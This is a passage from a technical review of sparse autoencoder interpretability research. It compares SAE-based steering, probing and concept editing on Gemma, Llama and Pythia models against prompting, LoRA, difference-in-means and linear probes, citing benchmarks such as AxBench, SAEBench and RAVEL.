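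The researchers made 144 training examples for each concept. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 of them by answering randomly chosen instructions and working the concept into each answer. The other 72 are the Gemma model's ordinary answers to other instructions. The examples cost about $0.008 per concept, so a set for 16,000 concepts, the number of features in a small SAE, would cost roughly $130. This weakens the argument that SAEs are cheaper when researchers need many concepts, though SAEs still have the advantage that nobody has to think of the concepts beforehand.

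### The methods

Difference-in-means is the same subtraction that Templeton and colleagues used for their rival directions:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) with the concept and (1, 2) without it. The difference is (3, −1), which becomes about (0.95, −0.32) when scaled to length 1. The researchers add a multiple of this vector at every token.

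Difference-in-means captures anything that differs between the two sets of examples, not only the concept. In *AxBench*, GPT-4o mini wrote one set and Gemma the other, so the direction may partly reflect differences in the two models' writing styles. This may have hurt the method's performance.

Rank-1 representation finetuning, or ReFT-r1, also produces one direction per concept, but learns it through training. During training, the direction w first detects the concept by giving each token the score ReLU(w · x), where x is the token's activation. The method then multiplies w by the average of the highest scores in the text, adds the result to the activations, and adjusts w to make the model more likely to write the example answers. ReFT-r1 therefore optimizes the direction for its effect on the output, which difference-in-means does not do.

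LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the model's weights instead of its activations. Fine-tuning a 2,000 × 2,000 weight matrix directly means adjusting 4 million numbers. LoRA keeps that matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two smaller matrices, of sizes 2,000 × 4 and 4 × 2,000, so it trains only 16,000 numbers.

For prompting, GPT-4o mini writes an instruction for Gemma to include the concept in every answer, even where it seems out of place. These instructions are fairly long, averaging 93 tokens when *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* repeated the procedure. Gemma 2 9B scored 1.079 in that repeat, almost the same as the original 1.075.

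To steer with SAEs, Wu and colleagues add the decoder direction of the feature that the label came from. In a second version, SAE-A, they use the training examples to pick the feature that best separates answers with the concept from answers without it.

### How the scoring works

As in Wang and colleagues' steering test, the score is the harmonic mean of a language model's three ratings, each 0, 1 or 2. With c for the concept, i for the instruction and f for fluency,

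score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any rating is zero.

In one example, each model had to explain natural selection while expressing the concept of positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model compared nature to an artist at work, then explained how birds' beaks evolve. It got 2 for the instruction, 1 for the concept and 2 for fluency, so its overall score, the harmonic mean, was 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. The model steered with an SAE feature began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and then praised the participants. It got 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2.

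Each answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average of 0.165 means that between about 8% and 16.5% of answers scored above zero. Differences between the averages mostly reflect how often each method's answers score above zero.

Unlike prompting, every steering method needs a coefficient, which sets the steering strength. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, chose the best strength using five of them and reported the score on the other five. This is fair in principle but noisy for a method that rarely succeeds, because one lucky answer out of five can determine which strength is chosen.

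The judge's ratings are about as reliable as one person's. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the original check, in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.58, about the same as the correlation of 0.57 among the people themselves. A single rating is therefore quite noisy, but much of the noise averages out over thousands of answers.

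### What Wu and colleagues found

| Model and layer | Prompting | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference-in-means | SAE | SAE-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 | 0.166 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.132 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 | 0.186 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 | 0.143 |
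| Average | 0.894 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 | 0.157 |

Features chosen by how well they classify text (SAE-A) were much better at recognizing the concept than the originally labelled ones, but they steered slightly worse.

Difference-in-means had only a modest lead over SAEs. It did better on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, and on 52% at layer 31 of the larger model. Some other simple methods did worse than SAEs. Steering along the direction learned by a linear probe scored 0.098 on average, and steering along the first principal component of the activations scored 0.105. So the results favour prompting and methods trained to change the output, not simple methods in general.

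An average of 0.165 may be little better than no steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that three unsteered models scored 0.159 to 0.169 on 50 concepts from the benchmark. Some concepts, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", are so broad that an ordinary answer can express them by accident. The unsteered score in the original experiment may have been lower, since several methods there scored around 0.1 or less. But when Yang and colleagues tested 50 text concepts on Gemma 2 2B, they listed only methods that raised the score by at least 0.1 over the unsteered model, and neither SAE method was listed.

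### Better labels and better features

Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal in May 2026, *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the labels were a large part of the problem, which Wu and colleagues had also acknowledged. Instead of asking a language model to describe each feature, they matched features to tags that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. Their procedure was:

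1. Run Gemma 2 9B on the posts and record the share of tokens in each post on which each feature is active.
2. Treat the feature as a detector for a tag, such as "baseball", that fires when this share exceeds a threshold.
3. Score every pair of feature and tag with a version of F1, which is high only if the feature fires on most posts with the tag and on few others. The version they used keeps scores comparable between common and rare tags.
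4. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features whose output score, the measure of whether amplifying a feature promotes its own tokens, is below 0.001. Keep the 50 best pairs.

They then steered the model with each feature and scored the answers using the same harmonic mean. With tags from several of the forums, the average was about as high as LoRA's score in *AxBench*, around 0.6 for this model. Prompting with the same tags still scored higher. In a control with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to the original low ones, so a more generous judge doesn't explain the improvement.

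Better labels explain only part of the improvement in steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept their selected features but went back to the Neuronpedia labels, the features still steered better than random ones. The output-score filter contributed only modestly. The two researchers could not get good steering from SAE features on Llama 3.1 8B, so it is unclear how well the method works on other models.

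### Is the comparison like for like?

The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect the scores.

| | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 sampled from Neuronpedia's labels | The 50 best matches per forum |
| Typical label | A descriptive phrase | One or two words |
| Layers | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Dictionary size | About 131,000 features | About 131,000 features |
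| Active features per token | More than in the other study | About 10 |
| Intervention | Adding the decoder direction | Clamping the feature |
| Choice of strength | Per concept, from 14 values, on 5 answers | Per feature, from 20 values, on 15 answers at a time |

The choice of concepts probably matters most. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the pairs that matched best, so their average describes the most promising features in the dictionary. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no good match for it. Their result shows that many features can steer well, but not how often steering would work for a concept chosen in advance.

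Their labels, such as "Dinosaur", are also easier to write about and easier for a judge to recognize than ones like "References to rental services and associated equipment". Prompting improved with the new labels too, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the model understanding them better. They reran prompting on their own concepts, so that comparison is fair. But they took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, so SAE steering on easy concepts matched LoRA on harder ones. They didn't test difference-in-means on the new concepts either.

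Dictionary size can't explain the improvement on the 9B model, because both studies used the same size. The original experiments on the 2B model did use smaller dictionaries, of about 16,000 features, and the researchers had to steer the instruction-tuned model with SAEs trained on the version before instruction tuning. Sparsity doesn't explain much either, since Jørgensen and Hansen got similar results from sparser and less sparse SAEs.

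The two papers disagree about how the original benchmark set the steering coefficient. Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one value for all features, and they present their own choice of a separate value for each feature as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the steering factor "independently for every concept" and then multiplied it by the feature's maximum activation. Both studies therefore tuned the strength for each feature, but Jørgensen and Hansen based each choice on three times as many answers, which should make a bad choice less likely.

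Comparing methods at their best steering strengths shows what each can achieve, but not how much it disturbs the model. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) instead compare methods at strengths that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount. Nobody has yet compared SAE features with the other methods this way on this benchmark.

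The judge also makes mistakes. It gave a "cavalry" feature a concept score of 0 when the model had started writing about a hungry horse, and gave the same score to a "Spain" feature that made the model write a code comment in Spanish. Such errors lower the scores for steering, but a small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another.

### Later results on the benchmark

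Since 2025, several steering methods have outperformed prompting on this benchmark, but none of them uses SAE features. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) collect scores at layer 20 and add their own method, A-PSR.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| One direction trained to imitate prompting | 0.311 | 0.903 |
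| One direction trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

RePS uses pairs of answers to train a direction that makes the model more likely to give the answer containing the concept. HyperSteer trains a separate network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept.

Heyman and Vandeputte started by measuring how a steering prompt changes activations. The change was large at some tokens and almost nothing at others, while most steering methods push every token equally hard. A-PSR therefore learns a strength for each token as well as a direction:

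x′ = x + α · ReLU(w · x + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine how strongly the method pushes activation x in that direction. The method does this at every layer and trains all these parameters so that the activations match those the prompt produces.

The method in the third row of the table intervenes in the same way as SAE steering, by adding one fixed direction at one layer, but it scores 0.903 on the larger model, compared with 0.191 for SAE steering. So a single direction at layer 20 is strong enough to steer with, and training on examples finds better directions there than the SAE features.

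LoRA can also score much higher than it did originally. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 on Gemma 2 2B for a version with slightly larger matrices, of rank 8, compared with about 0.64 for the original. Matching LoRA's original scores is therefore a less impressive result for the best SAE features than it was in May.

Prompting looks better again when researchers count more kinds of damage. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the same 500 concepts and added measures such as mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects, averaged over eleven measures. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

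On 50 text concepts with Gemma 2 2B, prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.11. A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 but lowered the instruction rating by 0.48. Difference-in-means raised the concept rating by only 0.31, and lowered the instruction rating by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. A user who cares most about the concept may still prefer A-PSR, despite its larger drop in the instruction rating. The prompting results also depend on a good prompt. A fixed one-sentence instruction raised the concept rating by 0.77 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.30.

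### Steering with many features at once

SAEs do better when researchers use labelled examples to combine many features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared such combinations with difference-in-means on three tasks outside AxBench. They chose sets of 100 to 1,500 features that differed between desired and undesired outputs, weighted each decoder direction by the feature's average value and added up the results.

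On Llama 2 7B, steering with plain difference-in-means produced the desired sentiment in 45% of cases and non-toxic text in 68%. Steering with the SAE features that had the largest differences in average value raised these rates to 60% and 81%, and adding similar neighbouring features raised them to 63% and 85%. Fluency fell slightly. On Gemma 2 2B the gains were smaller, and on a third task, which tested which of two conflicting facts the model uses, the SAE combinations did no better than difference-in-means.

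*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* applies AxBench's scoring rule to answers written for six levels of learning, such as "understand" and "create". Optimizing sparse features gave the best score on five of the six levels. On "understand", difference-in-means scored 0.752, optimizing ordinary activations scored 0.907 and optimizing sparse features scored 0.950. Most of the gain over difference-in-means on that level came from optimization, and using sparse features added 0.043.

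These results suggest that a dictionary can help separate useful parts of a direction from noise. They provide little evidence that individual labels are correct, because a sum of hundreds of features can work even if many labels are wrong.

### Control and causation

The evidence favours prompting for controlling a model, or a method trained on examples if prompting is not reliable enough. Jørgensen and Hansen agree that prompting is hard to beat. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less suitable for products, but they consider it useful in research for checking feature labels.

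For that purpose, the overall score can be misleading. When Gemma was steered with their "China" feature and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended the Forbidden City and other sights in Beijing. The answer scored 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. The steering failed as an attempt to control the model, but the answer is good evidence that amplifying the feature makes the model write about China.

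The concept rating alone is therefore a better measure of whether a feature has the effect its label describes. On this rating, the features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected scored close to prompting, while random features with Neuronpedia labels scored further below it. This result is the strongest support in these studies for the causal role of individual features, though it covers only the best-matching pairs.

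Jørgensen and Hansen go further and treat successful steering as confirmation of a feature's true label. They clamped features to values between 100 and 575 on every token, so their claim is too strong for the same reason as in the Golden Gate demonstration. The trained directions have the same limitation. ReFT-r1 and A-PSR score well because training selects whatever changes the output, whether or not the model normally relies on it.

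If steering with a feature works less well than prompting, that is not evidence against the feature's causal role, because developers train models to follow instructions and a prompt can act on every layer at once. Comparing the feature with other features is more relevant, as in the output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

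## What can probing benchmarks show?

Probing tests what a researcher can read from a feature. On most benchmarks, probes built from a few SAE features do worse than ordinary linear probes trained on the same activations. This matters for detecting concepts, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the model uses the features.

### How sparse probing works

An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation. A sparse probe uses only k of the SAE's features, where k is often between 1 and 128. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built theirs as follows:

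1. Collect texts that contain the concept (positive examples) and texts that don't (negative examples), and set some of each aside for testing.
2. Run the language model on the remaining texts and compute every feature's value on the last token of each text.
3. For each feature i, calculate Δᵢ = |average fᵢ on positive examples − average fᵢ on negative examples|.
4. Keep the k features with the largest Δᵢ.
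5. Train a logistic regression classifier on the values of those k features.
6. Test the classifier on the texts set aside.

They measured success by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that the ranking in step 3 favours features with large values. Suppose one feature varies widely and averages 50 on positive examples and 45 on negative ones, while another is always 2 on positive examples and 0 on negative ones. The first feature ranks higher because its averages differ by 5 and the second's differ by 2, even though the second separates the examples perfectly. Putting all features on the same scale before ranking them helps when k is below 32 but makes little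 difference above that.

### One feature or many

With k = 1, the probe tests whether a single feature matches the concept, as a feature label implies. Karvonen and colleagues focus on this case in SAEBench. Every SAE they tested did much better than a probe that used a single number taken straight from the activation, which got 65% right on Gemma 2 2B.

A large k tests something else. If w is the direction of a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction x̂, then

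w · x̂ = w · c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w · dᵢ)

A probe on all the features can therefore match any linear probe on the reconstruction by giving feature i the weight w · dᵢ. Its success would show that the reconstruction preserved the information, even if no single feature meant anything. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) likewise treats fitting a probe to the whole dictionary as answering a different question.

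Letting a probe use even a few more features can change the result. For a widely used SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin measured 72% accuracy on SAEBench's original five datasets when the probe used one feature (k = 1) and 85% when it used five (k = 5). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, at k = 5, dictionaries with part of their weights frozen at random values score only 3–8% below fully trained ones.

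### Feature absorption

A single-feature probe can fail because the feature is inactive on some examples that fit its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the first letters of words. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to mean "starts with S". As a detector it had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. It was active on most words beginning with S, but on "short" a feature for that specific word was active instead.

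The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions s and t of length 1, so its activation on "short" is s + t. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features to reconstruct this activation, and the sparsity penalty Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ is 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" feature instead has the decoder direction s + t, it can reconstruct the activation equally well by itself, with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favors turning off the "starts with S" feature on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

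They confirmed it with ablations. For the word "short", the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the part of its decoder direction that pointed along "starts with S", ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. So the model used the first-letter information on this word, but the feature with the matching label didn't carry it.

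A feature can have a good average score even if it misses some of the cases it should detect. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that is active on 95% of words starting with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. If it is never active on other words, its AUC is still 0.975, because the missed words tie with the negative examples. But no threshold can separate them from those examples. Such misses would be a serious weakness in a feature meant to detect deception.

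Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a few recognizable features divide one concept between them. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A probe with k = 2 can combine them. With absorption, adding the "short" feature to the S probe would recover only "short", and every other absorbed word would need its own feature.

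### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to outperform probes trained on raw activations when good training data is hard to get. A probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activations. They tested this on Gemma 2 9B with 113 datasets, covering tasks from recognizing basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

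They first trained five kinds of ordinary probe on the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the probe with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and chose again. The change in test AUC measures how much a researcher would gain from having SAEs available.

Adding SAE probes to the methods a researcher chooses from can lower the test score. Suppose the SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and logistic regression scores 0.90, but their test scores are 0.87 and 0.89. The researcher picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on the test. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

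| Condition | What changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Only 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5–95% of examples positive | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts unlike the training texts, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

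For the last two conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would have been misleading.

A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on one of the shifted datasets, which used French translations. The feature was inactive on the French phrase for "living room", so the label fitted the English examples but was too broad. Other features can work across languages, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did.

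Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team added ordinary probes that learn which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels write in a post about the work that early wins for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they built a stronger baseline.

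Other researchers have reported better results for SAE classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that these results need not contradict the 113-dataset study, because the experiments differ in how they combine tokens, select features and choose baselines. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that beating a weak baseline doesn't show that the SAE helped.

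### Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a single, more practical task. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as its word count. To test the probes on unfamiliar prompts, the team used other datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

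The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. On familiar prompts, its AUC was at most 0.003 lower than that of the probe on the model's activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 lower for the original SAE. The lost information was therefore most useful on unfamiliar prompts.

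They give several possible explanations for the rest. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may do so but the SAE learned those concepts badly. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the meaningful ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

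The team decided to deprioritize fundamental SAE research, at least for a while, and to keep SAEs as one tool among others. Smith and colleagues say the probing result alone would not have been enough for this decision. They also cite negative results from other groups, including those in Kantamneni and colleagues' work and in *AxBench*.

### AxBench's detection scores

The steering benchmark *AxBench* also has a detection test, in which each method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the negative examples use a related word in a different sense, which makes them harder. These are average AUCs over the same four combinations of model and layer as in the steering test:

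| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
| SAE, feature the concept's label came from | 0.695 |

Using labelled examples to choose the feature closes most of the gap between SAEs and the best methods. The low score of 0.695 is therefore largely due to the feature labels, since the dictionary usually contained a much better detector than the feature with the matching label. But the better SAE score is just 0.003 above that of a classifier that uses only word counts, so it isn't strong evidence that the feature captures anything more abstract than vocabulary.

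### New results in 2026

Most 2026 results confirm the gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats the available baselines on SAEBench's original probing test but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so the contents of a perfect dictionary are known. Linear probes detected the true features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Because the probed concepts are the true features here, a mismatch between human concepts and the model's own can't explain the gap.

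Chanin used the same artificial data to check whether sparse probing is a good measure of a dictionary's quality. Across the SAEs tested, probe accuracy with k = 1 had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. With k = 16, accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so a dictionary can score almost perfectly without matching the true directions closely.

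One result is more encouraging for dictionaries built without labels, though not for SAEs. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) groups similar activations into regions instead of splitting each activation into features. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, choosing one region per concept with AxBench's labelled examples gave an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for the SAE under the same selection rule and 0.946 for difference-in-means. The 0.937 is the best of ten versions, but four others also beat the SAE. On this test, good detection did not require splitting activations into sparse features.

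*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) questions the conclusion that researchers should simply use linear probes. When a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear probe can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts because the concepts interfere, as in the pentagon example. The paper proposes a better search for the few features that explain each activation. That could make sparse methods more competitive, but the near-perfect result on harmful intent shows that linear probes don't always fail on unfamiliar data.

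### Readable does not mean used

If a probe does well on new text, the concept can be read from the feature, at least on similar text. This doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In the earlier toy example, a probe could read the topic perfectly from feature B, which had no effect on the score.

A probe can also succeed by using numbers unrelated to the concept. Suppose an activation has two numbers, c + n and n, where c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly c, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). The second number carries no information about the concept, and the probe uses it only to cancel the noise, but steering along (1, −1) would still change it. This may be one reason the linear probe in *AxBench* detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than the SAE features.

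A poor score isn't evidence that a feature is unused, either. The "short" feature is very poor at detecting words that start with S, yet the ablation showed that the model relied on it to name the first letter of "short". The model may likewise use the living-room feature in English text.

### Alignment with human concepts, not discovery

Karvonen and colleagues call sparse probing a diagnostic test. An SAE is trained without concept labels, so a high score with k = 1 shows that it learned a human concept without supervision. It may still score lower than a linear probe, which is trained on the labels. Probing benchmarks also cover only concepts that people have already labelled, so they can't measure how well an SAE finds concepts nobody thought to look for.

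This is a good defence against the losses on familiar data, but it is less convincing for unfamiliar data, where both research teams had expected meaningful features to help. Both have since become less sure of this. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues doubt whether even an ideal SAE should win.

The same experiments also led to small discoveries about the datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a question-mark feature separated their harmful and harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before training the final probes, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, because the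 ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop.

Kantamneni and Engels later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running their logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most to punctuation. They still found the SAE much more convenient, because labelled features were already available online. They also expect the simpler method to miss an accidental pattern that is only the second or third strongest in a dataset, but it could appear as a separate feature in an SAE.

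## Can one concept be changed while others stay the same?

A selective edit aims to change one fact or concept, and it fails if it disturbs others that researchers have chosen to keep the same. This tests a feature's label more strictly than making the model produce a topic, as with Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the bridge even where it was irrelevant. A feature labelled "country" should affect answers about countries but not answers about languages, though steering it strongly may change both. SAE features have passed some tests of this kind, but mostly in groups, and researchers often used the desired answers to help choose the group.

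### Moving Paris to Japan

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, wrote a test around things that have several known attributes, including 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates. For a city, the attributes are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. To test whether some features carry the country, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the feature values at the last token of "Tokyo".
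2. Run it on a prompt that asks for the country Paris is in. At the last token of "Paris", replace the values of the chosen features with Tokyo's and let the model finish. The answer should change from France to Japan.
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other city's. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The overall score is their average, so a cause score of 0.8 and an isolation score of 0.6 give 0.7. If the model answered every prompt correctly beforehand, an edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, which gives an overall score of 0.5.

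Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on cities and other items absent from the methods' training data, and separately on new prompt wordings. One of the methods, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a small set of directions so that swapping the activation along them produces the desired answer. A multi-task version also trains the directions to keep the other answers unchanged.

| What the edit swaps | New items | New wordings |
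|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions from DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions from multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE features scored slightly below the 50% that an edit with no effect would get. But the SAEs were small, with 16,384 features, and the features were chosen with a linear classifier for how well they predicted the attribute, not for their effects. The edited activations also lacked any information the SAEs had failed to reconstruct.

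Country and language were one of the hardest pairs to separate, even for methods trained to separate them. Language and continent were easier. Huang and colleagues suggest that changing some attributes unavoidably changes others. A model that really placed Paris in Japan might reasonably predict that people there speak Japanese, so a low isolation score doesn't always indicate a flaw in the dictionary.

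### The learned mask

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a mask that selects features by their effects. The mask mᵢ is 1 for features whose values come from Tokyo and 0 for those that keep their Paris values:

new fᵢ = mᵢ fᵢ(Tokyo) + (1 − mᵢ) fᵢ(Paris)

The mask was trained on 7,000 examples, half of which require the answer to change and half of which require it to stay the same, and tested on 3,000 others. A combination of multi-task DAS and a mask, trained without an SAE as an upper reference point, scored 0.87.

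The mask selects features using the desired answers, so the test involves supervision. A high score therefore shows that some set of features in the dictionary can make the edit, but not that anyone could have found that set by reading feature labels.

The sets can also be very large. When Hoang and colleagues used such a mask to find features for a city's country, it selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features from the ReLU SAE, 3,654 from the Matryoshka SAE and 2,828 from the TopK SAE. These counts probably overstate how many features matter, because copying a feature that is inactive for both cities changes nothing. Of the 12,900 features, 5,185 had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts. Even so, a set this large would be hard for a person to check. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that dictionaries with frozen random weights reach similar editing scores.

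### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had people choose which features to remove. Their method, SHIFT, removes an unwanted signal from a classifier without needing examples in which that signal and the wanted one differ.

They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia 70M, a very small model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers then:

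1. estimated which SAE features had the largest effects on the classifier's accuracy, which gave a circuit of 67 features;
2. read the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it affected most, and judged whether it was relevant to the profession;
3. ablated the 55 features they judged irrelevant, such as those promoting language associated with women;
4. optionally, trained the classifier further on the original data.

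The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how well the classifier's answer predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives profession accuracy for the worst-performing of these four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
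| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The main alternative to SHIFT, concept bottleneck probing, classifies a text only by how close its activation is to each concept vector in a list. SHIFT did better, and with further training it did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

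This is good evidence that the labels were useful, since people chose the features by reading about them and the edit had the intended effect. Marks and colleagues also note that ablating these features gave the same profession accuracy as ablating features chosen with balanced data. That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because each set has 55 features drawn from the same 67, so the two must share at least 43. The table doesn't include results for ablating 55 random features from the circuit, which would show how much the human judgements added. The researchers also knew that gender was the signal to remove, although the method is meant for cases where nobody knows the signal in advance.

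### Why ablation tests completeness

SAEBench includes two automated tests based on SHIFT. Karvonen and colleagues chose to ablate features in these tests because an edit that overwrites or amplifies features can succeed even if it misses most of the ones that carry a concept.

Suppose a probe detects gender by adding up three features, which contribute 5, 3 and 2 to its score, and outputs "woman" when the total is above zero. Fixing the first feature's contribution at −10 changes the total from 10 to −5 and reverses the output, although the other two features still carry the information. Ablating the first feature leaves a total of 5, so the probe still outputs "woman", and removing the signal requires ablating all three features.

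Spurious correlation removal (SCR) follows SHIFT but replaces the human judge with a second probe, trained to detect the unwanted signal. The researchers ablate the features that contribute most to that probe and see how far the biased classifier improves on balanced data:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

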